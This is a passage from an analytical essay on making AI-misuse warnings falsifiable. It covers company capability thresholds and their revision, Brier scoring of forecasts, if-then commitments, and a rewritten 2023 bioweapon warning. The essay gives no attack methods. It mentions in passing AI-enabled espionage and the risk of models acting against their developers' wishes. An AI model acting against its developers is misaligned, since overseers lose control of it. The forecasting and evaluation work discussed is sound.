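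| February 2026 | Anthropic turns some of its commitments into recommendations for the industry | Nine months after the first ASL-3 release | One company cannot meet the highest requirements alone |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons | The month before Claude Mythos 5 | To match the threat of concern more closely |

Only Google DeepMind's change and the last one altered what counts as a dangerous ability to help with biological weapons. The others removed a risk from the list or changed what a company must do about one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion unconvincing. OpenAI's framework no longer sets a level of persuasive ability for a model to reach, so it can't be used to confirm a warning about AI persuasion.

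OpenAI's release rule changed less than its risk labels suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had said it would release nothing above Medium risk, would now consider releasing High-risk models if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new rating describes what a model can do before them. Anthropic's February rewrite was a larger retreat. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now says it will "strive to advance" recommendations that it had partly presented as its own unconditional commitments, although it still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both of its biological thresholds.

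The new CB-2 wording is the best documented case of a company raising the required capability. Until May 26, 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, it must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called this a clarification and said its earlier reasons for clearing models would also hold under the new definition.

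Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, replied that the new threshold was strictly harder to reach and that "clarification" was a poor description of the change. He argued that many obstacles together protect the world from a novel weapon, so a model that removed several of them could be dangerous even if it didn't match a leading virologist. He also suspected that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists.

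"Strictly harder" overlooks that Anthropic also lowered the damage the weapon must be able to cause, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. A model could in principle meet the new definition and not the old one. But Mowshowitz is right about the kind of help required, and the change mattered within three months. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic said its models might give significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, significant help would have been enough if the weapons were destructive enough. Anthropic may be right that no model would have met either threshold, but that is no longer obvious.

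The timing of these changes does not prove bad faith. Companies find the flaws in a definition mainly when they have to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster around the time a model gets close to meeting it. Anthropic said it had found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". But outsiders can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one unless the company also reports whether the model met the old definition.

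Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, now expects both kinds of departure from the written rules. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless in doing so, he thinks the company will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. He does not object to every relaxation of the rules, but thinks companies should need much better evidence to relax them when a release is waiting. His prediction fits the record fairly well. It also implies that a threshold judgement reflects a company's view of a model's overall risk more than whether the model met a definition fixed years earlier.

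Even if a definition never changes, it can become impossible to test whether a model meets it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A "not yet" based on such tests would be the same whether the model had improved a little or a lot.

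### The same moves by sceptics

An old joke among computer scientists, which Douglas Hofstadter credited to Larry Tesler, defines AI as whatever machines have not done yet. A sceptic can define dangerous AI similarly. A hypothetical sceptic might have said in 2022 that a model would be worrying if it beat virologists at practical questions. When a model does so, the sceptic says that beginners still need hands-on laboratory skill. If a trial later shows that models help with that too, the sceptic says that the real obstacle is spreading the virus. Each obstacle is real and reasonable to ask about, but the sceptic has never said which evidence would be enough.

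The two surveys of forecasters may contain a real example. Matching the best virologists seemed to matter much less to the second group, surveyed after o3 had done it, than to the first. But the samples were different, so this does not show that any individual changed their standard.

Pointing to laboratory skill as an obstacle can be a fair objection. OpenAI had already named this obstacle in September 2024, seven months before o3 matched the virologists. A sceptic who raised it afterwards was repeating a condition already on the record, and the laboratory trial then tested that claim and could have disproved it.

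Sceptics can also dismiss each incident as less than a catastrophe. They are right to do so when the warning was of mass deaths and the evidence is theft and spying, but it becomes an evasion if they won't say how much harm would count. For example, a sceptic might call an attack on one hospital too small, then call an attack on fifty hospitals ordinary crime because criminals were attacking hospitals before AI.

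Suspicion about motives can also make "not yet" unfalsifiable. When Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, a US senator reacted with alarm. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that the senator was being played by people who used dubious studies to seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A company's interests are a good reason to ask for independent evidence. But developers hold most of the records of how people misuse their models, so rejecting whatever they publish because they have a commercial motive would rule out almost all evidence of misuse.

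### Famine and five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made both an elastic warning and a dated one. He began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and that no emergency programme could now prevent it. The decade had terrible famines, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, because new crop varieties and fertiliser raised harvests in much of Asia. Later printings extended the period to the 1980s. In 2009, despite the failed forecast, Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future.

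In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought \$200 worth of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The metals lost about 58 percent of their real value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for \$576.07.

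The bet worked because no one could dispute the outcome, but a clear outcome can still be weak evidence about the larger claim. The bet didn't settle who was right about population, because metal prices swing a great deal and are a poor measure of hunger. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran it for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time.

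Simon could be selective too. In 1995 he declined a new bet that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered on fifteen environmental and social trends, because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. His objection was reasonable, since the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, for example, does not itself show whether people are worse off, but he had earlier bet on metal prices, which were not a direct measure of welfare either.

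In 2023, one of the Llama 2 researchers suggested a looser bet to sceptics. It included no measure of "almost no effect" on biological research, so nobody could have collected on it.

### When "not yet" is a fair answer

Critics can be too quick to call a warning unfalsifiable. A short period without attacks is only weak evidence against a claim about a rare event, and it is no evidence at all before the period the claim covers has begun. Mowshowitz goes further in his review of the August risk report. He argues that very few people want to cause a pandemic and that they face many obstacles, so probably nobody will do it until well after AI has made some of them able to. If he is right, years without an attack would follow the arrival of the capability. This is plausible, but anyone who believes it gives up most of the evidence that attacks or their absence could provide, and has to rely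 on tests of the models instead.

Mowshowitz gives some weight to the absence of disasters. Writing about a different danger, models acting against their developers' wishes, he said that the lack of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the underlying growth in risk.

Revisions can be fair too, if the forecaster said beforehand what would justify them, as Google DeepMind did for its alert thresholds. Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be a "living document", which is much weaker notice because readers learn to expect changes but not what evidence would lead to them.

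A revision that nobody announced in advance can still be justified if it makes a new prediction that might fail, as the Neptune hypothesis did. Rodriguez and colleagues blamed the models' bad advice for much of the disappointing laboratory result only after the fact, but their explanation implies that beginners using current models should do clearly better in a large repeat of the trial. If they do not, that would count against the explanation. Someone who says only that the 2025 models were not good enough has made no such prediction, and could say the same about the 2026 models.

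## How to write a warning that can be scored

A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by settling eight things before publishing a warning.

| Part | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model must be able to do, and whether its safeguards are on | After a weak result, the forecaster can say that the danger requires a better model |
| Actor | Who gets the help, and with how much training, time and money | A case involving a government laboratory passes as proof of a warning about amateurs |
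| Harm and its size | What happens, and to how many people or at what cost | A theft confirms the warning, or no attack is ever big enough |
| Date, or a probability for each year | When the forecast ends | The danger is always still on its way |
| Comparison without AI | What would probably have happened anyway | AI gets the blame for an attack that ordinary tools made possible |
| Resolution criteria | Which evidence makes the forecast true, false or void | Both sides claim the same event |
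| Judge | Who applies the criteria | Forecasters mark their own work |
| Concession | What the forecaster will admit after a failure | The failure changes nothing |

A forecaster who states the size of the harm has to work out what an attack would need to achieve. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from \$100 billion in economic damage and estimates that, to cause that much, attackers would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. No recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused even a thousandth of that disruption.

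A warning can specify a scale and a date and still be impossible to settle. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker \$400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. COVID-19 was easily large enough, but Rees wins only if it came from a laboratory. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the bet was still open for this reason, and Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, discussed whether it was time to name a winner. The bet did not specify how certain anyone had to be about the cause.

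The programme responsible for scoring a forecast may also end before it can do so. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on whether human bioengineering will cause a major outbreak among people, animals or plants before 2030. In 2025, the crowd put the chance at 7 percent. The programme has since ended, more than three years before the answer is due. One participant had already complained that a criterion about new plant diseases was too vague to give a clear result.

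Forecasters leave out the concession more often than any other part. Parry and colleagues included it in their survey by asking people, before they knew the result of the 2025 laboratory trial, how different results would change their estimates of the outbreak risk.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) shows how to word a capability and an actor precisely. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. People can accept such a promise whether they expect the capability next year or never, because it requires little until a model meets the condition. Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

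In Karnofsky's main example, the condition is that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent. The person would have a college education, perhaps \$50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Ideally, testers would give people with that background the model and basic equipment, then compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Nobody can safely run that experiment with a real weapon, so he proposes laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute.

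The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues was much like this. Of the participants who could use models, 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, though with sampling error the true rate could be as high as about 13 percent. They had less time than Karnofsky's attacker, but the laboratory supplied everything they needed, and making a real weapon would take further steps. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of his 10 percent for people with this little experience.

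Karnofsky also advises developers to leave a buffer and act when tests suggest a model is getting close to the capability, so a forecaster should not count their action as proof that the model has it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) extends the approach to six possible capabilities.

A company can rewrite a commitment before its condition is met. After Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, a critic argued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always relied on governments acting, and had generally discussed "escape clauses" for a developer whose rivals did not follow the same rules. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky argued for the change and now considers the earlier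 strategy of specific commitments a mistake. A forecaster needs no escape clause, because a forecast does not put anyone at a disadvantage to a rival, so its wording can stay fixed and a judge can still use it after companies change their commitments.

### Separate forecasts for capability, attempt and harm

A single probability of mass deaths doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Suppose one forecaster sees a 90 percent chance that models can help novices make a dangerous virus, a 10 percent chance that someone then attempts an attack with that help, and a 10 percent chance that the attempt kills many people. Another forecaster puts the same three chances at 10, 90 and 10 percent. Both arrive at a 0.9 percent chance of mass deaths, so a year without an attack cannot show which of them understands the danger better, but a laboratory trial of whether models help novices can, because they disagree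 sharply about its result.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* similarly divides the risk into what attackers can do, whether they are willing, and how much damage follows. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The report estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write the exploits that the worst worms need, worms that damage data would plausibly cost the world billions of dollars more each year. If AI never gives attackers that ability, this estimate can't be scored, but a forecast that it would do so would be wrong.

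### The Brier score and the questions that have resolved

Averaging Brier scores over many questions turns separate forecasts into a track record, and a lower average is better. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts and the results.

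Other questions were directly about attacks. The forecasting website Metaculus ran two with a deadline at the end of 2024: *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >\$1B in a G20 country* (2023). The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a third, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which closed in July 2026.

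| Question | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating rises from Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons rises from Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| OpenAI's rating for model autonomy rises from Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises from Medium to High | 40% | Void | – |
| A major cyberattack uses language models in an important way | 0.4% | No | 0.00002 |
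| An AI cyberattack causes an infrastructure disaster costing over \$1 billion | 0.5% | No | 0.00003 |
| A state-linked, AI-enabled attack disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country | 4% | No | 0.0016 |

The three scored questions about OpenAI average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent. That result depends heavily on the weapons question. In May 2025, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* expected it to resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced the framework the question was about. Epoch AI later reported a "yes" and wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition. Without that question, the average would have been 0.14, which is quite good. OpenAI's High ratings were precautionary, so a strict judge could reasonably have refused to count them as proof of the ability.

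The forecasts on the attack questions scored nearly perfectly, but a forecast of zero for all three events would have scored even better. A forecast of 70 percent would have scored 0.49 each time, so these scores are enough to identify an alarmist, but not to tell whether 0.5 percent was a better estimate than 3 percent.

A single rare event can't show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose the true yearly risk of a large epidemic is 1.5 percent, and one forecaster says 1.5 percent while another says 0.3 percent. In a year without an epidemic, the first gets a Brier score of 0.000225 and the second 0.000009. Lower is better, so the less accurate forecaster gets the better score. That will happen in 98.5 percent of years, and the first epidemic will take about 67 years to arrive on average.

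The criteria for the attack questions also have gaps. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* reproduces the rules of the first Metaculus question, which required a death, \$10 million in damage, or a hospital, government facility or large company unable to perform basic functions. Someone asked whether mass phishing emails written by a language model would count, and got no answer. The RAND question was more exact and easier to satisfy, since a two-hour outage could be enough and AI-written phishing counted as using AI. But press reports calling an attack "AI-powered" could also satisfy the AI requirement, so a journalist's choice of words might have decided the result. None of the three questions asked whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI.

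State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* gives a misuse prediction with a clear scoring rule. The prediction comes true only if an AI-driven attack or deepfake causes an emergency UN Security Council session or urgent NATO consultations. A scheduled debate does not count. As of July 2026, that had not happened. But the prediction has no probability, and the publication that made it also grades it.

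### Indicators that change more often

Forecasters can build a record much faster on events that happen every few months. They could predict how many intrusions companies report each quarter in which AI did most of the hands-on work, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tests, and how many novices complete a repeated laboratory trial with and without AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks other useful measures, including the difficulty of the cyber tasks models can complete. It records that models managed only apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025.

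Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance to each of a series of independent events, and 70 percent is the true probability of each. After 20 events, the forecaster has about a 77 percent chance of beating someone who always says 50 percent. After 60 events, that rises to about 94 percent.

People who predict AI test scores well may not predict harm well. Participants in the 2025 survey predicted most benchmark results fairly well but did worse on real-world effects such as AI companies' revenue. Predicting the number of confirmed intrusions is therefore better practice for forecasting cyberattacks than predicting scores on hacking benchmarks, even though investigators miss some intrusions.

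### A warning from 2023, rewritten

On June 5, 2023, Matt Clifford, an adviser on AI to the British prime minister, told TalkTV that biological weapons or cyberattacks "could kill many humans", given the capabilities he expected models to have in two years (The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within* (2023)). He later said that headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. His warning could be read as a forecast of what models would be able to do or of deaths. Separate forecasts for capabilities and deaths would have prevented the confusion.

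This version covers only biology, because a warning about cyberattacks would need different tests and harms. Clifford gave no probabilities, so the ones here are invented.

> There is a 60 percent chance that by June 5, 2025, developers will have released at least one AI model that, with its safeguards off, makes novices at least twice as likely to succeed at the laboratory work of making a virus. Novices are people with some university education and almost no laboratory experience. The test is a randomised trial in which at least 100 novices do harmless tasks that stand in for the real work, one group with the internet and AI models and the other with only the internet. This forecast is true if the group with AI completes the whole sequence at least twice as often, and false otherwise. The trial may start up to six months after the deadline, and if nobody runs one, the forecast is void.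 There is a 5 percent chance that between June 5, 2023 and June 5, 2025, a government or court will publicly state that a person or group not working for any state used an AI model in an attempted biological attack meant to kill at least 100 people. There is a 0.5 percent chance that such an attack in the same period will kill at least 100 people and that the judges will find it would probably have failed without AI. Three judges will decide by June 5, 2026. The forecaster names one, a critic names another, and those two choose the third. They will use this wording even if AI companies change their own definitions. If the first forecast fails, the forecaster will say publicly that models helped novices less than expected, and will mention the failure in any later warning with a new date. If either of the others fails, the forecaster will not cite a company's announcement about its models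 as a substitute for an attack.

| Forecast | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60% | False: 5.2% finished with models and 6.6% without | 0.36 |
| Attempt | 5% | False, as far as is publicly known | 0.0025 |
| Harm | 0.5% | False | 0.000025 |

The three scores average 0.12, which looks respectable only because two of the forecasts gave low probabilities to rare events. The 0.36 is the useful score because it shows that the warning failed at the first link, what the models could do for novices. It doesn't show how many people would have used the ability if they had had it.

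The trial was small, so the capability verdict could be wrong. The earlier estimate gives about a 13 percent chance that the models more than doubled success at a typical task, and allowing for that improves the expected score only slightly, to 0.33. The rewritten warning also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in 2023 could have known that a suitable trial would take place.

A different rule could have reversed the result. If the test had been whether any leading developer would say it could not rule out dangerous help with biology, Anthropic's statement of May 22, 2025 would have made the forecast true two weeks before the deadline, and it would have scored 0.16. If the rule had named OpenAI, the forecast would have missed the deadline by six weeks, because OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17. The trial is the better test because the warning was about what people could do with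 a model, while an announcement also depends on how cautious a company is.

### Objections to precise warnings

A precise warning might tell an attacker which ability to look for. Usually the forecaster can avoid this by describing the result and leaving out the method. The rewritten warning, for example, names no virus or technique. If the question itself is sensitive, the forecaster can show it to fewer people. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament kept a question about engineered pathogens out of the main event because of this risk and asked it in a separate survey (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

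A forecaster can also give the full text to a trusted judge and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later sees the text can recompute the code to check that nobody has changed it. The judge must know how many forecasts the person has hashed, or someone could hash ten and reveal only the one that came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* describes a bet about COVID-19 whose terms its writer kept private for a different reason, to avoid biasing the result. A conditional forecast doesn't help with hazardous information, because the condition may be the part that needs to stay hidden.

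Critics also object that "60 percent" sounds like a measurement when it is only a judgement. A judge or a conditional forecast doesn't remove this problem, but giving a range helps, and the National Cyber Security Centre already attaches ranges to words such as "unlikely". Using vague words is no more honest, since readers supply their own numbers. Rough figures also do little harm to a Brier score. If the right probability is 50 or 70 percent, saying 60 worsens the score by only 0.01 on average.

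Secret evidence is harder to deal with because the public cannot check a forecast about test results that a company or government withholds. A trusted judge can check it for them if the judge sees the evidence and publishes at least a verdict. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a version of this, in which outside experts without major conflicts of interest will sometimes review the company's risk reports with few or no redactions. But Anthropic appoints the reviewers, and in February 2026 none of its models yet required a review. A judge the forecaster and a critic choose together would be more convincing.

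Finally, a warning may not come true because people acted on it. The right tool for this case is a conditional forecast, in which the forecaster gives one probability for a world with new safeguards and another for a world without them, as the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did. The judge scores only the forecast whose condition holds, so if governments and companies act on the warning, the judge cannot test the more alarming forecast for a world without new safeguards. But safeguards that block users do not change what a model can do when testers switch them off, so the judge can still score the forecast about capability.
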